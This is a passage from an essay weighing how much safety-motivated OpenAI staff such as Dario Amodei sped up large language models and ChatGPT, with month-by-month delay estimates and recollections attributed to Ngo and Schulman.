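Removing everyone at OpenAI who was motivated by safety would change much more, because it would also affect the base models. According to Ngo, GPT-1 was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, but Dario Amodei pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, partly on the grounds that alignment research needed stronger models. Amodei also led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 GPUs. Ngo adds that the others most likely to have launched a product like ChatGPT were also nominally motivated by alignment. Without any of these people, the field would have been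 left mostly to companies such as Google and Meta.

In the middle case, PaLM arrived eight months before the last ingredient, so it could have come up to eight months later without affecting the result. If it had come a year later and everything else had stayed on schedule, the delay would rise from 7 months to 11. But the other ingredients also depended on large models, and Self-Instruct used GPT-3 itself. If the whole sequence had slipped by a year, the delay would be 19 months, and if it had slipped by two years, 31.

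Google was building fairly large language models before GPT-3, including T5 in 2019 and Meena in January 2020, so a delay of many years seems unlikely. But few people then expected scale to matter so much. Ngo remembers Jan Leike arguing to DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that advanced AI might be about six years away because of scaling. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else there was sympathetic except Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder.

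Schulman has since said that, with full hindsight, a few people could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a December 2025 interview, takes this to mean that labs lacked insight and conviction more than computing power. If so, a few people with that conviction could have changed the schedule a great deal, and OpenAI's safety-motivated staff included several of them. But a similar group elsewhere could have done the same.
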